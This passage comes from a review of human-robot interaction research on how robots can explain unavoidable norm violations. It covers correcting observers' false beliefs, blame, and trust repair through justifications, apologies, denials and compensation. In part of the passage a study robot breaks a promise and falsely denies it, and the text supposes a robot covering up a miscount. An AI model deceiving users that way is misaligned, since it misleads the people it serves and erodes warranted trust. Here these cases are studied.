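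In about 40% of cases, people did not ask for an explanation even though the robot's plan looked worse than another on their map. According to the theory, they should have wanted one. The researchers looked for a trend, such as fewer requests as people came to trust the robot, and found none. They think the most likely reason is that people have a limited ability to reason about plans, which would mean that some participants never noticed the better route. A user will notice a missing watch but may not notice a violation with no visible result, so a robot that explains only when asked would leave some violations unexplained.

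People also varied in how often they made requests, with some asking very often, others much less, and fewer in between. A household robot that serves the same person for months could learn which kind of user it has.

### Which corrections people find useful

*Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) used plans for transporting cargo to compare how much importance people gave to equally complete corrections about the robot's situation, goals and actions. People preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

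The correction in the shop is about the situation, since there was no second coin. The robot could add the effect of its purchase by saying, "Paying for the glasses used up my only coin." This tells the observer that there was only one coin and why buying the glasses ruled out the watch. But if the observer is wrong about how much money there was, the robot has to correct that error even if people find statements about effects more appealing.

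In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) tested understanding more strictly by having people use the correction. They gave 200 people recruited online an incorrect description of a delivery task. Participants made a plan that worked according to this description. The researchers then told them the description was wrong, explained the error, asked questions about it and had them fix their plan. Participants could not test the new plan while fixing it.

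Half the participants used VizXP, a display that shows the plan's actions and the resulting situations as pictures and highlights what went wrong. The other half received text. Kumar and colleagues analyzed data from 170 people, after excluding those who could not make a working plan from the faulty description or failed the attention checks.

| | Visual display | Text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 83 |
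| Fixed their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% |
| Questions answered correctly, on average | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| When the error was about actions | 5.09 | 4.48 |
| When the error was about the starting situation or goal | 5.72 | 5.02 |

The difference between the display and text in how many people fixed their plan was not significant (p = 0.303). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the study's figures runs from 7 percentage points in favor of text to 22 in favor of the display. Kumar and colleagues cite research that suggested a larger benefit, in which students answered about 65% of test questions correctly after seeing words and pictures, and under 40% after words alone. Among people with a computer science background, 80.0% of the 30 who saw the display fixed their plan, compared with 58.5% of the 41 who saw text, but these groups were small.

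Participants in both groups answered more questions correctly when the error was about the starting situation or goal. This is mildly encouraging for a dispute about coins, but the two kinds of error came from different versions of the task, and one version may have been easier.

Overall, a third of the participants failed to fix their plan after receiving an accurate explanation of the error, even though they had already shown that they could plan and could earn a bonus. A robot that assumes its correction has worked, and updates its estimate of the observer to match, would often be wrong about people like them. The shopping robot could check by asking what the user will pack for the next trip. A user who says "two coins" or "a card" has probably understood.

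Krarup and colleagues asked users of their model restriction system whether they found its explanations satisfying. The median answer was "somewhat agree" in one group and "neutral" in the other. Users found comparing plans useful, but one wanted the result as a sentence and another wanted to see what the robots were doing. Like the landmark study, this study measured how much people liked the explanations but didn't test what they had learned.

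### Understanding without a reason to doubt

These experiments gave participants little reason to reject a correction. Chakraborti and colleagues warned people that their maps might be wrong, and Kumar and colleagues told participants that the task description contained errors. In the belief revision experiments, Vasileiou and colleagues described the source of the explanation as trustworthy so that participants would not discard the explanation.

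The user who packed the robot's purse may remember putting in two coins, so accepting the robot's correction means trusting the robot over their own memory. The participants in the map study had no such memory. They had just learned the building's layout from the same researchers who then corrected it, so their belief was easy to give up.

The corrections were also always accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues state that the robot's model need not be true, but the map study scores people's answers as if it were, so no participant could earn points by rejecting what the robot said. A study of this kind measures how often people accept true corrections, but not how often they accept false ones. People who accept 90% of true corrections are weighing the evidence if they accept only 20% of false ones, but are believing nearly everything they hear if they accept 85%. The robot that overlooked the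 voucher needs a user who weighs the evidence, because it will look in the basket only if the user resists its explanation.

Most participants in the map study strongly agreed on a questionnaire that their trust in the robot had increased. The robot had made no mistakes during the game, so their answer may have been reasonable. But the researchers did not test whether people would rely on the robot more afterward or still check a doubtful claim.

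The map study also tested only one kind of difference, the layout of the building, which is easy to show on a screen. The VizXP experiment covers errors about how an action works, which are harder to draw. In both experiments, people judged or made plans based on whether the plans worked and how efficient they were. Nobody had to decide whether a robot could have avoided a theft or a broken promise. Someone who cares about the norm may check the explanation more carefully or be less willing to listen to it, and the experiments don't show which. The map studies had 22 and 27 participants, mostly young and largely male, so they would be a weak basis for predicting how a wider public would react.

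### More recent designs

Two newer experiments have features that a better test could borrow. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which 70 people saw an AI agent do something unexpected in a modified version of the video game Crafter, and 37 of them received explanations. The agent had learned by trial and error instead of planning from a written model. The researchers set out to measure separately whether people could identify the cause of the failure, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the agent and how much mental effort they needed. They can therefore distinguish an explanation that teaches people something from one that only makes them feel better about the agent.

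Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system for explaining conflicts among goals on 131 people in 2026. A language model handled the explanations for 66 of them, and fixed templates were used for the other 65. Participants received £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how good a plan they reached, so they were rewarded for using what they had learned. However, nobody started with a false belief for the system to correct, and the study, like the map study, left out everyone who never asked for an explanation.

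A test for the shopping robot could combine these features. Participants would pack the purse themselves and then see the robot return without the watch. One group would hear nothing, another only "It was impossible for me to buy everything", and a third that there had been only one coin. In each group, half of the participants would have packed one coin and a button that passed for a coin, and the other half would have packed two real coins, one of which the robot overlooked.

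Before answering, participants could pay a small fee to see a photograph of the purse's contents. The researchers would record who looked, who concluded that the robot could have kept every norm, and what each person packed for the next trip. The results would show whether the correction persuades people when it is true and whether it does when the robot has miscounted.

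## Whether such explanations reduce blame and restore trust

An observer who accepts that the robot had only one coin may still blame it for the missing watch. Whether they do depends on what people consider when they assign blame, which psychologists have studied in detail for human offenders. Trust is a separate outcome, because a user may stop blaming the robot and still be unwilling to send it shopping again.

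### What people consider before they blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, divide the judgment into steps. Someone notices an event that breaks a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If so, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally, and the answer determines what they consider next:

- **If the agent acted intentionally**, they consider its reasons. A good enough reason justifies the action and leaves little blame.
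- **If the agent did not**, they consider whether it should have prevented the event and whether it could have. They blame the agent only if it had both the obligation and the capacity. Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being physically able to stop it.

Imagined alternatives matter because they make an event look preventable. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on a seat belt. Even unfair alternatives can have this effect. In another study they cite, people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently judged the assault more preventable and blamed the victim more.

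Suppose the observer in the shop sees the missing watch as a failure and blames the robot, because they believe there were two coins and the robot could have brought both objects home. If they learn that there was only one coin, they will see that the robot could not have brought both home. The theory predicts that they should then blame it less, even though it was still obliged to run the errand.

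But the robot left the watch behind on purpose, and an observer who sees this will consider its reasons instead. It left the watch because taking it would have been theft, but this justifies the decision only if the robot couldn't pay. An observer who falsely believes there was a second coin will find it a poor excuse. Correcting that belief should therefore lower blame whether the observer sees a failure or a decision. This is an inference from the theory, which Malle and colleagues developed for people, not robots.

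*People systematically update moral judgments of blame* (Monroe and Malle, 2019) gives some reason to think that people revise blame they have already assigned. But other findings suggest that a correction may not be enough. Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care. If the robot knew the prices before it left home, perhaps it should have asked for another coin.

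*Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments on this effect of knowledge. People judged an actor with relevant knowledge to be more of a cause than an ignorant one who did the same thing. They also thought of more ways the knowledgeable actor could have changed the outcome, and this accounted for the difference. The explanation "I had one coin and each object cost one" shows that the robot knew both facts, so the explanation may draw attention to the moment when the robot set out.

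*Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that blame may be part of a repeated process in which influence runs in both directions. If so, someone who already blames the robot may look for another alternative when the first one fails. This would favor monotonic explanations, which also address the cash machine.

If there was only one coin, the correction may also shift blame to whoever packed the purse. When that person is the observer, accepting the robot's explanation means accepting some of the fault, so they may resist it.

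### Two messages

The robot can say that every possible plan would have violated some norm and, separately, that it kept the more important norm.

When every option is morally bad in some way, explaining that a robot could not avoid a violation may not be enough, because people may still judge it by which option it chose. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who were to blame for the accident.

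An earlier paper, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), found that people generally thought it permissible for a human to sacrifice one person to save several, but still blamed the human more for doing so than for doing nothing.

The priority message may not be enough either, because an observer who believes there are two coins can agree that theft is worse and still ask why the robot did not buy the watch.

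### Naming the norm that the robot kept

The best evidence for the priority message comes from Phillips and Malle's *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (2025). They distinguish an explanation, which gives the reason a robot acted, from a justification, which also gives the norms and values the action upheld. In the shop, "I left the watch because I had one coin" would be an explanation. Adding "and taking it would have been theft" would make it a justification.

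In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong moral choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. In the shop, a user might still think the errand mattered more but trust the robot with the next one because they have learned that it weighs norms.

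This result favors adding the norm to a factual correction. It does not show that a factual correction is useless, because the disagreement in these experiments was about values, not facts.

Other experiments found much weaker effects. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, had a robot explain morally ambiguous behavior in terms of general aims, such as doing what is good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the choice of aim made no significant difference. When the robot was in the room, the choice of aim affected responsibility only for behavior that bore on liberty and oppression, where people held the robot less responsible if it said it was doing what was normal. Trust did not change significantly.

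The two sets of results may be compatible. Phillips and Malle use "justification" to mean an explanation naming a norm that outweighed another, and "I did what was logical" does not name one. If this explains the difference, the shopping robot should mention theft specifically and not just say that it followed its rules.

### A norm or an incapacity

A robot often has both a moral and a practical reason for not doing something. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked which reason people want to hear. In their opening example, Alice asks a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his computer password. The robot could reply that it would be wrong to help, that its arm motors are too weak to lift the backpack, or both.

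Each reply has a drawback. If the robot mentions only the norm, Alice may think it is strong enough to carry the bag. If it mentions only its weak motors, she may think it would have helped if it had been stronger. Giving both reasons takes longer and may make the request sound less serious than it was.

In the experiment, people saw videos in which someone told a small robot to push a cup onto a person called Gabbie, drop it on her or throw it at her. These actions differed in difficulty. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee, which changed how wrong the command was. Participants chose the robot's reply they preferred across the nine combinations. Hanson and colleagues conclude that a robot should consistently mention the norm when it rejects a command, and that the context determines whether it should also mention its inability to carry it out.

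This suggests that "I could not pay for both" is not the best answer in the shop, even though it is true and complete, because it leaves open whether the robot would have taken the watch if it had thought of doing so. "I had one coin, and I don't take things I haven't paid for" makes clear that it would not have. The case for giving both reasons is also stronger in the shop than in the experiment, where either reason was enough for refusing to throw coffee. In the shop, both were needed, since the shortage of money only ruled out buying the watch and the ban on theft only ruled out taking it.

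The evidence is indirect, however. Hanson and colleagues measured which reply people preferred, not how much they blamed the robot. Their robot was also refusing to do something wrong, while the shopping robot has to explain a norm violation it has already committed. People may be less receptive to a moral reason from a robot that has just let them down.

### The shopping robot's evaluation

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their shopping robot's answers on 89 people recruited online. Each participant read five conversations between the robot and a human, all in one of three versions:

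- **The full version** used the system's own answers, including its replies to follow-up questions about other plans and the rules they would have broken.
- **The short version** used brief answers written by the researchers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."
- **The literal version** had the same content as the full one, but with the robot's logical formulas translated word for word. One rule came out as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

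Participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, how well they understood how it made decisions, and how much they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The second column below gives partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the version accounted for. The last two columns compare the full version with each of the others.

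| Rating | Partial η² | Full against short | Full against literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | 0.25 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Understood how the robot decides | 0.28 | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Trusted it to obey norms | 0.12 | p = 0.060 | p = 0.004 |

The full version did better on both measures of understanding. On trust, its advantage was significant only over the literal version, although the paper's discussion reports the hypothesis about trust as confirmed for both. The literal version differed from the full one only in its wording, so the significant result shows that people trust a robot more when it speaks normal English. Only the comparison with the short version tests whether a fuller account of the rules and alternatives increases trust, and that result is suggestive at best.

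The study also provides almost no evidence about the impossibility message. When the human asked why the robot did not buy everything, the robot answered that this was impossible, and this answer was practically the same in the full and short versions. The full version mostly added information about rules and how they compare, so any benefit from that addition supports the priority message.

All three ratings were also people's own impressions. Krarup and colleagues' study of ethical principles went beyond these impressions by having people predict the robot's next judgment, but neither study measured how much people blamed the robot.

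### When "I could not" is hard to believe

A correction can lower blame only if the observer believes it. Suppose the user is 90% sure that they packed two coins. The robot reports that there was one. If that is true, it would certainly say so. If there were really two, it would still say so with probability r, because it had miscounted or was covering something up. By Bayes' rule, the user should now believe in the second coin with probability

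0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1)

If r is 0.05, this comes to 31%, and the user will probably drop the complaint. If r is 0.5, it is 82%, and the explanation has barely changed the user's mind. The user is then also 82% sure that the robot has said something false, which can give them a second complaint.

*Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) reports an experiment on human-robot interaction (HRI) that supports this concern. Phantom costs are the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too good. Participants read about a person or a robot that offers them a cookie and explains that it has just eaten with friends and had some left over. In half the versions, it also offers two dollars to anyone who eats one.

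The 292 people in the analysis rated how plausible it was that the speaker had eaten cookies with friends. The average was 5.45 out of 7 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. People who found the story less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the speaker less and were less likely to take the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues had expected implausibility to affect trust in the speaker's morals more than trust in its competence, but they found no difference between the two effects.

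They also distinguish sufficient explanations, which would account for the behavior, from plausible ones, which people can believe of the agent giving them. The completeness test in model reconciliation checks something close to sufficiency, but not plausibility. "I can carry only one thing at a time" would account for the missing watch, but a user who has seen the robot bring in three bags of groceries would suspect it of hiding something.

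The experiment measured plausibility without varying it, so people may have found the robot's story hard to believe because they already distrusted the robot. Offering a cookie is also very different from breaking a norm. Even so, the result is a reason for the robot to include something the user can check. "There was one coin and a button in the purse, and the button is still there" is more believable than "there was one coin", because the user could soon find out if the robot had made it up.

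### Denials and apologies

"I could not have paid for both" is an excuse, because the robot admits that the watch is missing and denies only that it could have prevented this. But an observer who believes there was a second coin thinks the robot could have prevented it, so the excuse may sound to them like a denial. Research on denials therefore gives some idea of how they may react.

Among people, a denial sometimes restores more trust than an apology. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants acting as hiring managers watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted the accountant more after an apology if the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, but more after a denial if it was deliberate misconduct.

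Sebo and colleagues tested the same strategies with a robot and 82 participants. Each participant played a ten-round shooting game against the robot, which promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship. In the third round, it used the power-up anyway. It then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or triumphantly announced that the participant was immobilized. After the round, it either apologized or denied having pushed the button.

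Participants soon had a chance to freeze the robot in return, though this earned them only about 58 points on average, compared with about 90 for the other power-up. They were significantly more likely to retaliate against a robot that had gloated and then denied it. So denying deliberate misconduct, which had helped the accountant, backfired for the robot. This may be because the hiring managers had only heard an accusation and could give the accountant the benefit of the doubt, while the players had just seen what the robot did.

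An observer in the shop is somewhere between the two. They did not see the robot at the till, but if they packed the purse, their own memory is evidence against the robot. The experiment also tested only false denials, so it can't show how people react to a true statement they believe is false, which is the shopping robot's problem.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, describe the evidence on apologies, denials and promises by robots as inconsistent, and suggest that the effects may depend on what kind of mind people think the robot has. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's (2025) laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or a lack of integrity. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation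 was the most effective strategy because it increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reduced discomfort.

Compensation is useful in a dispute because the parties do not have to agree on what happened. The robot can say that there was only one coin and offer to go back for the watch with another. An apology is harder, since "I'm sorry, it was my fault" would be false if the robot did everything it could. It can still say it is sorry the watch is missing, which is true whether or not it was at fault.

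The priority message may restore less trust than an admission of error. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people carry out a simulated military mission with a human or robotic partner who led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error restored people's trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice restored only trust in its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

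This seems to conflict with Phillips and Malle's finding that justifications restore trust even in people who disagree. But the partner in the mission had put speed ahead of the participant's safety, and its explanation implied that it could have been more careful. An observer who believes there was a second coin may likewise hear "I kept the more important norm" as an admission that the robot had a choice and did not put the user first. So the robot should establish that it could not pay for both before it explains why it did not steal.

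The experiment also suggests that a robot that did overlook a voucher may restore more trust by admitting the error than by defending its choice. A robot that made no error should not claim one to get the same benefit.

### The missing experiment

The central prediction of this approach, that correcting an observer's false belief in a violation-free plan reduces blame, appears to be untested. No published experiment seems to have varied both whether a robot broke a norm and whether the observer held such a belief. The map study by Chakraborti and colleagues corrected false beliefs, but the robot broke no norm. The experiments on justification and trust repair involved norm violations, but did not examine whether correcting a false belief about the alternatives reduced blame.

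An experiment could test it by having the robot come home without the watch in every version and varying three things:

- **The norm.** The user either instructed the robot to bring the watch or only mentioned that it would be nice to have. Leaving it behind breaks a norm only in the first case.
- **The belief.** Half the participants see what looks like two coins go into the purse. The others see clearly that one of them is a button.
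- **The message.** The robot says nothing, gives the impossibility message, gives the priority message, or gives both.

Participants would rate how much they blame the robot and whether it could have brought the watch home honestly, once before the message and once after it. They would then decide how much of their own money to give the robot for another errand, which would measure trust separately from blame. When the robot had been instructed to bring the watch, the theory predicts these changes:

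| Participant believes | After the impossibility message | After the priority message |
|---|---|---|
| There were two coins | Blame falls if they accept the message | Little change |
| There was one coin | Little change | Blame may fall |

Suppose the impossibility message lowers blame by 0.4 standard deviations among people with the false belief and not at all among the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 196 people in each group. The design has 16 groups, so it would need 3,136 participants. That is fewer than Phillips and Malle had across their three experiments.

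The most informative comparison would be with the people who knew about the single coin all along. If the impossibility message reduced their blame of the robot just as much, correcting a false belief could not be the reason, because they had none. They would be responding simply to being given an explanation.
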